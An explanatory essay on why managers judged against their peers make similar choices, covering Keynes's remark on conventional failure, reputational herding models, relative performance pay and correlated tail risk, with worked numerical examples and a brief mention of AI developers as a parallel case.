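# Why managers judged against their peers copy one another, and whether AI developers do the same

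## What career concerns, herding and shared tail risk are

In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), the British economist John Maynard Keynes wrote that, according to worldly wisdom, it is "better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally". He was writing about people who invest other people's money, and economists have since developed a good deal of theory from the idea. Clients and employers judge these managers against their peers, so a loss that everyone in the trade shares may harm a career less than a loss one person suffers alone. If so, managers have a reason to make the same choices, and a rare disaster may then hit the whole industry at once.

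The remark closes a passage in chapter 12 about two ways to invest. An investor can try to forecast what an asset will earn over its whole life, or guess what the market will pay for it a few months from now. Keynes thought that most professionals tried to guess the market, and that this was sensible. It makes little sense to pay 25 for a share you believe is worth 30 if you also expect the market to price it at 20 in three months. A long-term investor has a further problem when committees, boards or banks manage the funds, because average opinion will consider his choices rash. If they succeed, the committee only becomes more convinced that he is rash. If they lose money at first, which Keynes thought very likely, the committee shows him little mercy.

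Keynes had written much the same of bankers five years earlier, after the German banking crisis of July 1931. *The Consequences to the Banks of the Collapse of Money Values* (1931) describes a "sound" banker as one who, when he is ruined, is ruined "in a conventional and orthodox way along ...", so that nobody can really blame him, rather than one who foresees danger and avoids it. Keynes gave no figures for either claim; he drew on what he had seen as a City trader and insurance executive.

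### Who judges, and why they compare

A fund manager answers to clients, who can withdraw their money, and to an employer, who can promote or dismiss him. A banker answers to a board, shareholders, depositors and government supervisors. These judges see results at intervals, such as a quarterly return or an annual profit. They rarely see the reasoning behind a choice, and they cannot directly observe ability or the losses that could have happened but did not.

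Comparing managers with their peers is a reasonable response to this ignorance. A fund's return in a given year is roughly the sum of the whole market's return, the manager's skill and the manager's luck. Subtracting the average return of similar funds removes the market's part. A 12% loss can look like bad management, but if similar funds lost 15%, the fund did comparatively well.

Comparing a manager with peers can make skill much quicker to detect. Suppose a manager's skill adds 2 percentage points a year, the market's returns have a standard deviation of 15 points, and the manager's own luck has a standard deviation of 5. A client who looks only at the raw return needs about 250 years of results before the 2 points equal two standard errors. A client who compares the manager with a large group of peers needs about 25. That is still longer than most clients wait, so even a careful client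 is judging mostly luck.

Subtracting the peers' results removes every loss they had in common, without distinguishing losses the market forced on them from losses they all chose to risk.

*A Peer-based Model of Fat-tailed Outcomes* (2013) describes the fund manager's complaint about being judged against his peers. For the same break-even return, he sees little benefit when the herd does badly and loses his job when it does well.

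Some of the data on how clients behave conflict with Keynes's view. In *The Greenspan Era*, a speech to central bankers, Rajan (2005), then head of research at the International Monetary Fund, plotted the money flowing into the average American mutual fund against its returns. Good results relative to peers drew in a lot of new money, while bad ones drove out much less. So unconventional success does pay, at least in that market. Rajan also noted that there was very little systematic evidence that past investment performance predicts future performance, which makes clients' habit of chasing past performance harder to defend.

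He contrasted this with the bankers of the 1950s and 1960s, who were extremely conservative. They drew a largely fixed salary, regulation limited competition, and the main threat to them was a run by depositors. Competition later made managers' pay and the client money they attract depend on their results relative to rivals. Economists call this relative performance evaluation.

### Career concerns

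People have career concerns when their choices are influenced by how those choices will affect what future employers or clients believe about their ability. The standard account is the economist Holmstrom's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999), written in 1982 in response to Eugene Fama's 1980 argument that managers' care for their reputations would by itself keep them honest and hard-working. In Holmstrom's model, a manager's output is the sum of ability, effort and noise. Employers see only the output, and they set next year's wage by what it suggests about ability. The manager therefore works harder than a fixed wage would warrant, to look able. Employers know this and allow for it, but he cannot stop, because they would take a drop in output for a lack of talent. The pressure is strongest on young managers, because employers know least about them. Holmstrom found that reputation produces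 the right amount of effort only under narrow conditions. For instance, ability must keep changing, so that employers never finish learning about it, and the manager must care about next year's wage as much as this year's.

The second half of the paper matters more here because it is about risk. The outcome of an investment also changes the employer's opinion of the manager who proposed it. Suppose an employer thinks a manager is equally likely to be talented or not, and the manager can choose between two projects with the same payoffs and the same 70% chance of success. In the first project, a talented manager succeeds 90% of the time and an untalented one 50%. Success then raises the employer's estimate that he is talented to 64%, and failure cuts it to 17%. In the second, the success rates are 72% and 68%, so the estimate barely changes, to 51% after success or 47% after failure. The firm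 has no reason to prefer either project, but a manager who dislikes risk to his own wage will pick the second, or no project at all. In Holmstrom's terms, he prefers investments that would fail for reasons unrelated to him.

*Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (Heinsalu, 2018) later corrected mathematical errors in Holmstrom's analysis of effort and found that the results stayed qualitatively the same. Holmstrom himself qualified his argument about risk. He allowed that a manager whom the market undervalues might gamble to prove himself, and that the fear of risk shrinks if top talent earns disproportionately more. *Reputation, Risk, and Visibility* (Lukyanov, 2025) sharpens this qualification with a very small model. If the safe choice reveals nothing about ability, and outsiders see successes and failures equally well, career concerns do not in general make managers cautious.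 Whether they do depends on how the value of a career rises with reputation.

Holmstrom's model of career concerns does not imply that managers copy one another, because the manager in it has no peers. But a manager can easily attribute a loss to outside causes when the whole trade suffers it, and in 1990 David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein built a model of copying on a related idea.

### Herding

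In economics, a person herds when she chooses what others chose even though her own information, taken alone, favors a different choice. This is narrower than the everyday meaning of many people doing the same thing. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, count an investor as herding if she would have invested had she not known what others decided, but doesn't once she learns that they stayed out, or the reverse.

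The definition excludes a great deal of similar behaviour. If interest rates jump and every fund sells shares, the funds are responding to the same news, not reversing decisions after watching one another. Bikhchandani and Sharma call this "spurious" herding and consider it efficient, whereas true herding need not be. They imagine 100 investors looking at an emerging market, of whom 20 privately think it worthwhile and 80 do not. If the investors pooled their views, they would all stay out. But if a few of the optimists move first, some of the pessimists may take those purchases as evidence and buy too, and their purchases persuade others in turn.

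Nobody in that example is worried about a career. An information cascade is a run of people who copy earlier choices because they infer good information behind them. Reputational herding is copying to protect others' opinion of one's ability. Anti-herding is deliberately differing from the crowd to look able or to win a ranking. A fund manager could have all of these motives in one week, which is part of why they are hard to tell apart in trading records.

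### Tail risk, alone and in company

When managers herd into poorly chosen shares, their clients lose some money. Tail risk, a small chance of a very large loss, is a larger worry because it doesn't show up in returns in ordinary years. Rajan gives the example of a manager who sells guarantees against a borrower's default. Until the borrower defaults, the manager collects premiums every year, his returns look no more volatile than before, and he seems to beat his peers.

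As a rough example, a fund that earns an extra 1% in most years, but has a 2% chance each year of losing 60%, returns about 0.2 points a year less on average than one that avoids the guarantees. But it has an 82% chance of getting through ten years without the loss, so a client who compares ten-year records with those of peers will usually reward the manager with the worse strategy.

Rajan thought that hidden tail risk and herding reinforce each other in a boom. Managers accept the small chance that prices will collapse, and take comfort from knowing that their peers have accepted it too. After a crash, he thought, investors can do little to punish a manager who followed the herd, since the manager can blame the general collapse and find a job at another fund. Rajan was predicting from incentives, and he acknowledged at the time that nobody would know how serious the worry was until something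 had tested the system.

Correlated tail exposure means that many firms would suffer their rare large losses at the same time. Suppose each of twenty banks has a 2% chance of ruin in any year. The banks might each run a separate risk, or they might all hold the same bet, in which case they would be ruined together.

| | Twenty separate risks | One bet that all twenty hold |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given bank fails this year | 2% | 2% |
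| Expected number of failures this year | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Chance that no bank fails this year | 67% | 98% |
| Chance that ten or more fail this year | about 1.6 in a trillion | 2% |
| Chance of ten years without any failure | about 2% | 82% |

There are 184,756 ways to choose ten banks out of twenty, and the chance that one particular ten fail while the rest survive is about 8 in a billion billion. Multiplying these numbers and adding the much smaller chances of eleven or more failures gives the figure of about 1.6 in a trillion. With the shared bet, the chance that all twenty fail is the chance that the bet goes wrong.

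An examiner who checks the banks one at a time finds the same 2% risk of failure at each bank in both industries, and the expected number of failures is also the same. The industry with the shared bet even looks healthier from outside, because it will probably go a decade without a failure, while the industry with separate risks loses a bank about every two or three years.

The difference is in how the failures bunch, which matters because an economy can absorb one failed bank far more easily than twenty. If the damage grows with the square of the number of banks that fail in a year (an arbitrary but mild assumption), the expected damage is more than fourteen times higher with the shared bet. Economists use "systemic risk" to mean the chance that so many firms fail together that the whole system stops working.

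The banks of 1931 came close to the extreme case of twenty identical bets. *The Consequences to the Banks of the Collapse of Money Values* explains that a bank lent only part of the value of whatever the borrower pledged. The customary margin for marketable assets was 20 to 30%, which was ample for ordinary falls in price. Then raw materials and foodstuffs fell by about a quarter on average, many of them by 40 to 50%, and leading shares in most countries fell by 40 to 50%. Each bank's margin was sensible by the custom of the trade, but because all the banks followed that custom, a fall large enough to wipe out one bank's margin would tend to wipe out the others' too.

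Borio (2003), writing at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, argued in *Towards a macroprudential framework for financial supervision and regulation?* that supervisors were poorly equipped to notice when banks were making the same bet. They mostly set standards bank by bank, and they compared each bank with the average of its peer group, whatever the average bank was doing. The people best placed to see a shared bet were therefore using the same yardstick as fund managers' clients. Borio proposed that supervisors treat the financial system as an investor treats a portfolio, and ask how large its combined losses could be in a very bad year. He also noted that ordinary correlation is a loose measure of the danger, because banks' profits can move independently in normal years and still collapse together.

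Shared exposure doesn't require recklessness either. A bank that spreads its investments widely lowers its own chance of failure, but *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* weighs that benefit against the effect of many banks spreading their investments in similar ways. If the twenty banks in the example held a common, well-spread portfolio that cut each one's yearly chance of ruin from 2% to 1%, every bank would be safer and the expected number of failures would halve. But there would also be a 1% chance each year of losing all twenty, whereas with separate risks even ten failures were practically impossible.

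### Two questions

Why do people who are judged against their peers make similar choices, and do those choices turn rare losses into losses for a whole industry? Both questions apply to bankers, fund managers and the companies that train the most capable AI models, which watch one another's results closely. Answering one question doesn't answer the other, because banks that read the same news and buy the same bonds share a tail risk even if none of them copied another, and managers can copy one another closely in matters that could never ruin anyone.

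Some explanations of why managers copy one another concern reputation, as Keynes's remark does. Others concern pay, particularly contracts that tie it to peers' results. A third set concerns rescue, since governments may save banks that fail together but let a single bank go under. Sceptics doubt that copying happens at all. Economists writing for the New York Fed (2015) objected that earlier studies treated clusters of similar trades as herding, when a common reaction to public announcements would produce the same clusters. Bikhchandani and Sharma, who take herding seriously, concede that it may be impossible to tell the two apart from the data.

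## The reputation argument: a shared mistake costs less

Keynes thought conventional failures are forgiven because of the way committees think. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) shows that the same thing can happen when employers reason correctly. In its model, a manager who cares about his reputation in the labour market may copy another manager's investment and ignore substantial information of his own, which is rational for him but bad for society. The paper applies the idea to corporate investment, the stock market and decisions inside firms.

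### The 1990 model

Two managers consider the same investment, one after the other. It makes a profit if conditions turn out good and a loss if they turn out bad, and declining it earns nothing. Each manager is either "smart" or "dumb", and nobody, including the manager himself, knows which. Each privately receives a good or bad signal about the investment. The signal is informative if the manager is smart and noise if he is dumb.

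The first manager bases his decision on his signal. The second sees that decision, but not the signal behind it, and then makes his own decision. Afterwards everyone learns what conditions were really like, even if neither manager invested. Employers then use the two decisions and the outcome to update the probability they assign to each manager being smart. Each manager cares only about this probability, not about the profit.

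Scharfstein and Stein also assumed that smart managers tend to receive the same signal. Moreno de Barreda explains in *Reputational Herding* (2011) that smart managers see a piece of the same truth, while dumb managers see unrelated noise. But if the best available evidence is misleading, smart managers will all make the same mistake.

A numerical example shows how this affects blame. Suppose that half of all managers are smart and that good and bad conditions are equally likely. Smart managers' signals are right 80% of the time, and dumb managers' signals are right 50% of the time. Two smart managers always receive the same signal. Among 400 pairs of managers who all follow their signals, both are smart in 100 pairs, both are dumb in 100, only the first is smart in 100, and only the second is smart in 100.

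Both managers are wrong in 65 pairs: 20 with two smart managers, 10 in each of the two mixed groups, and 25 with two dumb managers. The second manager is smart in 30 of these pairs, so employers who see both managers fail should put the chance that he is smart at 30/65, or 0.46, barely below the 0.50 they started with.

If the second manager is wrong while the first is right, they can't both be smart, because two smart managers never disagree. That leaves 40 pairs in which only the first is smart, 10 in which only the second is, and 25 in which neither is. The second manager's reputation falls to 10/75, or 0.13. The same counting gives the rest of the table. The right-hand column shows the second manager's reputation if smart managers' signals are independent, so that they make their mistakes separately.

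| What employers see | Second manager's reputation, smart managers share a signal | Second manager's reputation, signals independent |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Both wrong | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Second right, first wrong | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Second wrong, first right | 0.13 | 0.29 |

Scharfstein and Stein called this "sharing the blame". Being right along with a peer also raises a manager's reputation more than being right alone, because agreement is itself evidence of skill. Bikhchandani and Sharma go further and write that a shared mistake raises the employer's opinion of the second manager, but this depends on how often smart managers are right. In this example, a shared mistake lowers his reputation slightly. If smart managers were right only 70% of the time, it would raise his reputation to 0.53, because failure would be weaker evidence against his skill and agreement would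 still be evidence for it.

Suppose the first manager has invested and the second has a bad signal. The two signals cancel, so the second manager thinks good and bad conditions are equally likely. If employers assume that he follows his signal, investing gives him an expected reputation of about 0.56 (the average of 0.65 and 0.46) and declining gives him 0.33 (the average of 0.13 and 0.53), so he invests.

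Employers also know that he would have invested whatever his signal was, so they learn nothing from his choice, and his reputation stays at 0.50 whether the investment succeeds or fails. Bikhchandani and Sharma describe this as preserving the fog around his ability. If he declined, employers would conclude that he had a bad signal and acted on it, and he would expect his reputation to fall to 0.33.

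Oddly, investing costs the managers nothing in the model. Moreno de Barreda points out that the second manager could always do the opposite of the first, if everyone expected that, and hide his signal just as well. Strictly, the model proves only that the second manager's choice will not reveal what he knows. Concluding that he copies requires the further assumption that managers settle on the convention that suits their clients better.

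### Copying without shared luck

Scharfstein and Stein believed that managers would copy one another only if smart managers' mistakes were correlated. Ten years later, in a comment on their paper *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that this was true only in a special case.

The special case is a particular prior, the chance of good conditions that everyone accepts before any signals arrive. Scharfstein and Stein chose it so that a manager learns nothing about his own ability from his signal. In the example above, the prior must be exactly 50%. If it were 60%, smart managers would receive good signals 56% of the time and dumb ones 50%, so a manager who received a good signal would think himself slightly more likely to be smart (53%).

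If the prior is exactly 50%, a second manager whose signal conflicts with the first manager's choice faces even odds. With independent signals, his reputation will be 0.62 if he is right and 0.29 if he is wrong, whatever the first manager did. He therefore expects 0.45 from either choice and is indifferent, so the correlation between smart managers' signals is enough to make him copy. At any other prior he would not be indifferent, even with independent signals. Ottaviani and Sørensen could find no clear purpose for the restriction. They also showed that it fails to rule out copying once signals can take a third, neutral value, even if the prior is 50% and the signals are independent.

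Copying can arise even without shared luck. Suppose the same managers have independent signals and the prior chance of good conditions is 60%. A manager of unknown ability is right 65% of the time, the average of 80% and 50%. After a good signal, the first manager puts the chance of good conditions at 0.39/0.53, or about 74%. After a bad one, he puts it at about 45%. His reputation depends only on whether he turns out to be right, so he invests on a good signal and declines on a bad one. The second manager can therefore infer the first manager's signal from his decision.

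Suppose the first manager invests, and the second manager's signal is bad. The second manager starts from 74%, and his own signal brings him back to 60%. If employers took his choice at face value, he would expect the following.

| Second manager's choice | If conditions are good (60%) | If conditions are bad (40%) | Expected reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invest | 0.62 | 0.29 | about 0.48 |
| Decline | 0.29 | 0.62 | about 0.42 |

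A manager with a bad signal would do better to invest anyway, so employers know they can't rely on him to report it honestly. He copies his peers, and employers learn nothing about him.

Suppose success pays the client 1 and failure costs 2. If the second manager copies the first despite a bad signal, the investment has a 60% chance of success and an expected value of 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. A client who knew both signals would turn it down. The second manager gets a bad signal 43% of the time after the first invests. Averaged over good and bad signals, the copied investment is worth about 0.21 to the client, compared with about 0.29 from an honest second manager.

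The second manager doesn't gain from copying on average, and clients bear the whole loss it causes. Before he sees his signal, his expected reputation is 0.50 whether or not managers are honest, because employers' opinions must average out to what they believed at the start. Copying protects his reputation if his signal turns out to be bad, but he gives up the reputation he would have gained from a good one.

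More generally, a manager in this example follows his own signal only while the evidence available before his signal puts the chance of good conditions between 35% and 65%. One investment raises that chance above 65%, which is enough to start everyone investing. It takes two refusals in a row to start everyone declining, because the prior leans towards good conditions. Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that copying is certain to begin eventually at any prior if the line of managers is long enough.

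If success paid 1 and failure cost only 1, an investor using his own money would also copy at 60%, as in an information cascade. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that the two kinds of copying look identical when gains and losses are equal and the signals are independent and either good or bad. In this example, failure costs more than success pays, so the investor would not copy. The second manager would copy whether failure cost the client 2 or 200, because the size of the loss doesn't affect the manager's reputation.

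The correction therefore makes copying easier to explain but weakens its connection to Keynes's remark. With independent signals, a mistake damages a manager's reputation equally whether he makes it alone or with others (0.29 in both cases). He copies because the first manager's choice makes it more likely that investing is right. A shared mistake does less damage only if smart managers get misleading signals at the same time.

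### When prices move

Both versions hold the price of the investment fixed. This may be reasonable for a company deciding whether to build a factory abroad, but not for the stock market, where early purchases push up the price that later buyers pay. Bikhchandani and Sharma, drawing on work by Avery and Zemsky, show that these price changes stop information cascades in simple markets. Suppose a share will be worth $1 or nothing with equal chance, and each investor's signal is right 65% of the time. After the first investor buys, the price rises to 65 cents. A second investor with a bad signal thinks the share is worth 50 cents and sells, while one with a good signal thinks it is worth 78 cents and buys, so the trade reveals the signal either way.

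They wrote in 2001 that it was unclear how far price changes would also prevent reputational herding. Dasgupta and Prat (2004) answered this question in *Asset Price Dynamics When Traders Care About Reputation*, with a model in which traders arrive one at a time to buy or sell an asset that will be worth 1 or 0 at the end. Some are noise traders, who trade for reasons unrelated to the asset's value. The others are fund managers, who care partly about trading profit and partly about reputation. After each order, a dealer resets the price to reflect what the order reveals.

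As trades accumulate and the price approaches 1, a manager gains less and less by selling on a bad signal, because little doubt about the value remains to profit from. The damage to his reputation from selling doesn't shrink in the same way, because he would almost certainly turn out to be wrong and look dumb. Above some price he therefore buys whatever his signal, and below some lower price he sells regardless. From then on trades reveal no information, so the price stops moving and never reaches the true value, however many managers trade.

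Dasgupta and Prat work through an example in which a quarter of traders are noise traders and half of the managers are good. Good managers' signals are always right, bad managers' signals are coin flips, and managers put 40% of the weight on profit and 60% on reputation. Managers follow their own signals only while the price is between about 14 and 86 cents on the dollar. Three purchases in a row take the price out of this range, from 50 cents to 69, then 83, then 91, where managers stop using their information.

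A manager with a bad signal at that point pays 91 cents for an asset he thinks is worth about 78. About one time in twelve, every manager who arrives after the third purchase buys the asset and it turns out to be worthless. Each of them has a large chance of gaining 9 cents and a small chance of losing 91, which begins to look like tail risk.

Dasgupta and Prat accept that judging managers by their reputation relative to other managers may lead some to trade against the crowd early on, but they find that this incentive fades as the price becomes more informative. If informed traders with no career concerns also take part, the price eventually reaches the true value, though more slowly than it would without the managers. And if those who sell to the managers have some market power, they can charge the managers for the boost to their reputations, so assets that have been rising sell for more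 than they are worth.

Dasgupta and Prat assume that clients see each of their manager's trades and compare it with the asset's final value. That is plausible for a pension plan or an insurance company, but they concede that it may be unrealistic for ordinary mutual fund investors, who seldom know what their fund holds.

### What the argument needs

Above all, the argument requires that outsiders cannot see the manager's reasoning. If employers could see the second manager's bad signal, they would judge him on it whether or not he copied. So the argument should be weaker where a manager can show his reasoning to someone competent to check it, and stronger where the reasoning rests on judgement or the people checking it know less than he does.

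Sharing the blame also depends on common luck, meaning that smart managers tend to be right or wrong together. Ottaviani and Sørensen consider two managers with unrelated projects, where the first manager's choice tells the second nothing about his own project. The second manager then has a reason to copy only if smart managers' signals are correlated anyway. Ottaviani and Sørensen doubt there is any good reason to expect this when projects are unrelated. Two banks lending against the same kind of property fit the argument better, because the same evidence can plausibly mislead both.

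The argument also requires managers to be fairly unsure of their own ability. Suppose the prior is back at 50% and employers still think half of managers are smart, but some managers have private reasons to rate themselves higher. In the running example, a manager who puts his own chance of being smart below 55% copies even if signals are independent. Between 55% and 67%, he copies only if smart managers share signals. Above 67%, he is willing to contradict the first manager because dissent now shows confidence. Some managers with poor prospects may then contradict the first manager too, to pass for able ones, which is a form of anti-herding. Career concerns can therefore push managers towards the crowd or away from it, depending on what they know about themselves.

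The calculations so far also assume that a manager values every gain in reputation equally, but Lukyanov's argument about the value of reputation suggests that he may not. Dasgupta and Prat give a simple alternative, in which a firm keeps a manager if he seems at least as able as a random replacement and otherwise dismisses him. Under this rule a manager who always copies keeps his job even after a disastrous investment, provided replacements are no better than he seemed at the start, because employers have learned nothing about him. If they believed he had followed his own signal, they would dismiss him after the shared mistake in the first table, since 0.46 is below 0.50, so he is safest if everybody knows that he copies.

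### Adding a rare disaster

In the original model, conditions are either good or bad, a bad outcome is an ordinary loss rather than a rare disaster, and everyone finds out soon afterwards.

A rare disaster is easy to add to the model. The managers still have independent signals, but in 98% of cases the investment now earns 1, and in the other 2% it loses 40. It earns 0.18 on average, so it's worth making without other information. A manager with a bad signal should put the chance of disaster at about 3.7%. The investment then loses 0.5 on average, so his client would want him to decline.

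But if employers took his choice at face value, declining would give him an expected reputation of about 0.30 and investing about 0.60. He is still 96% sure that the disaster won't happen this time, and if he declines and it doesn't, he will be the one who was wrong. He invests, and so does the first manager in line, who has nobody to copy. The shared belief that disaster is unlikely now leads managers to choose alike, as the first manager's choice did before.

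Suppose twenty managers face this choice and the disaster is coming. Typically, about thirteen of them will have bad signals, compared with about seven when no disaster is coming. If they pooled their signals, they would raise their estimate of the chance of disaster from 2% to about 46%, and none of them should invest. Instead, all twenty invest and are exposed to the same rare, severe loss, which most of them had some private reason to avoid.

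This requires more than Scharfstein and Stein assumed. The managers must all be exposed to the same disaster, or their losses would fall at different times. Ordinary years must also count as evidence against those who stayed out. If the 2% is a yearly chance, a manager who declines every year for thirty years has a 55% chance of retiring without being proved right.

The argument also depends on employers judging managers by whether they were right, with little regard to the size of the loss. This is probably the weakest of the three assumptions. A loss of 40 may close the firm, and the manager would then lose his job even if his reputation survived. Managers who expect this have a reason to heed the warnings, though a 3.7% chance of losing a job may not outweigh the much larger chance of looking foolish.

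Even with these additions, the reputation argument explains why managers fail to avoid a dangerous bet that others consider sound, but not why they would seek one out, because in this argument their reputations depend on being right rather than on how much they earn.

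## The pay argument: ranking against peers rewards similar bets

A manager who cares only about his reputation wants to be right, but one whose pay depends on beating the peer average worries about earning less than his peers. He may therefore copy them even if everyone already knows exactly how able he is.

### Why owners compare, and the side effect

Owners cannot watch a manager work, so they tie his pay to results. His pay then depends partly on luck, and a cautious manager wants extra pay for taking that risk. In the earlier example of a client trying to detect a manager's skill, subtracting the peer average from the manager's results also cuts their variance from 250 to 25. If the extra pay he wants is proportional to the variance, it falls by 90%, and he still has the same reason to work hard.

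Rajan gives another reason, specific to investing. Any manager can raise his average return by taking more risk, so clients who rewarded raw returns would encourage him to gamble. The practical solution is to restrict each manager to one style of investing and compare him with others who follow it.

Suppose a manager's pay rises and falls with the difference between his return and the peer average. His own idea has an expected return of 6% and a standard deviation of 20%. His peers all hold a different, unrelated bet with an expected return of 5% and the same standard deviation. If he joins them, the difference is always zero. If he keeps his own idea, the expected difference is 1 point, with a standard deviation of about 28 points (the square root of 20² + 20²). He would trail his peers in about 49 years out of 100, often by a wide margin. A cautious manager therefore joins them, although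 his own idea has a higher expected return and is no riskier for his clients.

He could also split the money. Suppose he is cautious enough to value the peers' bet no more highly than a guaranteed return of 1%. If his pay depended only on his own return, he would put about 56% of the fund into his own idea, because two unrelated bets are safer than one. If his pay depends on the difference between his return and his peers', he puts in about 6%. His clients then get an expected return of 5.1% with a standard deviation of 19%, instead of 5.6% with a standard deviation of 14%.

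### Why owners choose such contracts anyway

*Incentive Pay and Systemic Risk* (Albuquerque, Cabral and Guedes, 2018) presents a model in which owners foresee that ranking managers against peers rewards similar bets, but choose such a contract anyway. Each of two firms has shareholders who are indifferent to risk and a chief executive who dislikes it. The executive decides how hard to work, which the shareholders cannot see. She also divides the firm's money between a private project, whose risk is unrelated to the rival firm, and a common project, whose return is correlated with that of the rival's common project. All the projects have the same expected return and variance, so only her pay contract can give her a reason to prefer one.

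Her pay is a fixed sum, plus *a* times her own firm's return, minus *b* times the rival's return. If *b* is zero, she splits the money equally, simply to spread her risk. If *b* is positive, she loses pay whenever the rival does well, and she can insure herself by holding the kind of asset the rival holds. The share she puts into the common project is

½ + ½ × ψ × (*b*/*a*) × (the rival's share in the common project),

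where ψ is the correlation between the two firms' common projects. The more the rival puts into the common project, the more she does too.

The shareholders don't mind which project she picks, but safer pay costs them less because she will accept a lower fixed sum. Albuquerque and colleagues prove that both sets of shareholders therefore choose a positive *b*. Solving their equations for three values of ψ gives the following results.

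| Correlation between the common projects (ψ) | Weight on the rival's result (*b*/*a*) | Share in the common project | Correlation of the firms' returns if *b* were zero | Correlation of the firms' returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 54% | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 0.8 | 0.65 | 68% | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 81% | 0.45 | 0.85 |

The second and last columns match because the weight that removes the most luck from her pay equals the correlation between the firms' returns. Investing in the common project raises that correlation, which gives shareholders a reason to put more weight on the rival's result, which leads the executives to invest still more in the common project. But this loop is weak unless firms can find nearly identical bets. When ψ is 0.5, the executives barely move from an equal split.

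Albuquerque and colleagues measure systemic risk by the variance of the two firms' combined returns. When ψ is 0.8, the variance before pay is about a third higher than it would be without the peer comparison. The model's returns follow a normal distribution, which has no hidden risk of disaster, so the model explains why firms' returns might move together but not why firms would accept a small chance of ruin.

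The result still holds if the private project is slightly better than the common one, or if shareholders mildly dislike risk, although in the second case they choose a smaller *b*. It is stronger if the same investors own both firms. Each executive's move into the common project makes her rival's pay safer, and therefore cheaper, and common owners take that saving into account.

Price changes could weaken the result considerably. If a lot of money goes into the common project, its price may rise and its expected return fall, making the private project more attractive. Albuquerque and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the result would survive small price effects.

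### Borrowing

Leverage means investing borrowed money on top of the owners' own. Suppose that without any comparison to the rival, the executive would borrow 20 cents for each dollar of shareholders' money and put 60 cents into each project. If her contract adds the weight of 0.65 from the middle row of the table and otherwise stays the same, she still puts 60 cents into the private project but puts $1.25 into the common one, so she borrows 85 cents. All the extra borrowing goes into the common project because the comparison cancels some of the risk to her pay only there.

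When a manager borrows to make larger bets, her pay becomes more volatile, so shareholders respond by putting still more weight on the rival's result. Albuquerque and colleagues prove this response only when the common projects are weakly correlated, and rely on numerical solutions for stronger correlations.

The firms in the model also face no costs of financial distress. If they did, shareholders would want less borrowing and would judge executives less against their rivals, so firms would invest less in the common project. Limited liability, under which owners can lose no more than they put in, would probably have the opposite effect.

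### Dismissal and the average manager

Comparison with peers can also encourage similar bets when managers who seem to have low ability lose their jobs. *Corporate Conservatism and Relative Compensation* (Zwiebel, 1995) describes managers who choose between an industry standard and a better innovation, one with a higher chance of exceeding any given result. But employers can judge a manager's ability more accurately under the standard, because many peers use it and share the same luck, which employers can subtract.

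In a simplified example, an employer dismisses anyone who appears to trail his peers by more than 3 points. The comparison has a typical error of 2 points for managers who use the standard and 6 points for those who innovate. The innovation earns half a point more on average.

| Manager's true skill relative to peers | Chance of dismissal with the standard | Chance of dismissal with the innovation |
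|---|---|---|
| 6 points worse | 93% | 66% |
| Average | 7% | 28% |
| 15 points better | practically zero | 0.1% |

The weak manager wants an imprecise comparison because an accurate one would almost certainly get him fired. The outstanding manager is safe either way, so he takes the extra half point. The average manager would quadruple his chance of dismissal by innovating. Zwiebel finds more generally that very able and very weak managers are more likely to innovate than average ones. If the innovation is only slightly better than the standard, most managers who could adopt it don't.

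Managers may also be cautious for reasons unrelated to their peers. In *A Theory of Managerial Conservatism Arising From Private Information About Job Performance* (Stratton, 2026), only a manager's current employer can see how well he performs. He gets a small raise after a surprisingly good result and a large pay cut after a surprisingly bad one, so he avoids risky actions even if he doesn't dislike risk.

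### Hidden tail risk and the herd

Neither Albuquerque and colleagues nor Zwiebel explains why a manager would take a hidden tail risk. Rajan thought that managers have reasons both to stand out and to conform, and act on both. In his view, they stay close to their peers in the visible investments that make up their benchmark, and look for extra returns in risks outside it that clients cannot see.

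Rajan gives the example of money market funds, which clients treated as riskless. In 1994 several American funds came close to losing clients' money because they had raised their returns with risky derivatives, which failed when the Federal Reserve raised interest rates quickly. Hedge funds that traded on small price differences between bonds lost an average of 2.6% in their worst month between 1990 and 1997, then 6.5% in September 1998 and 6.1% in October. Rajan took this pattern as a sign that these hedge funds had in effect been selling insurance against disaster.

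Suppose a strategy adds 2 points to a fund's return in 24 years out of 25 and loses 60 points in the other. On average it loses about 0.5 points a year, since (24 × 2 − 60)/25 = −0.48, so clients would be better off without it. But a manager who abstains while all his peers use it lags them by 2 points in every ordinary year. He has a 66% chance of lagging for ten years in a row, by which time his peers would be about 22% ahead. When the loss comes, the managers who used the strategy all lose the same 60 points, so their ranking against one another doesn't change. The abstainer then ranks first, but his clients may already have left.

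This explains why a manager would join his peers in the strategy, but not why anyone would try it first. A lone adopter whose pay tracks the difference between his performance and his peers' falls behind on average, and has a 4% chance of trailing them by 60 points. A manager who is as cautious as the one in the first example and has the same form of utility function that Albuquerque and colleagues use would join only after about three-quarters of his peers had. An evenly balanced contract can therefore keep managers in a tail risk they already share, but it wouldn't lead them to take it on.

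Rajan thought that managers of young, small funds have the most reason to adopt a risky strategy first. If it works for a few years, new money comes in and their fees rise, and if it fails, they lose little because the fund was small. Managers of established funds have more future fees to lose and tend to herd instead. The young managers may therefore use the strategy to stand out, which raises the average that everyone else must match. Once enough of them have done so, established managers may find it safer to join.

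Herding can also make the disaster more likely, because when many managers buy the same assets, prices may rise far above what the assets are worth and then fall sharply and suddenly. If the strategy's popularity raises the chance of the loss from one year in 25 to one in 15, the strategy loses about 2.1 points a year on average, more than four times as much as before. But the abstainer still lags by 2 points in every ordinary year, so no one can tell from those years' rankings that the strategy has become worse.

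Rajan doubted that many managers would bet against the herd and so bring prices back to normal. Those who did would trail their peers until prices corrected, and few managers have clients patient enough to wait.

### Can rules on pay help?

Rajan thought that clients have too little reason to write contracts that discourage these strategies, even if they suffer from them. When a good run draws in new money, a fund's costs are spread over more clients, so existing clients gain from the pursuit of short-term results. Society gains little, though, because past returns are a poor guide to future ones.

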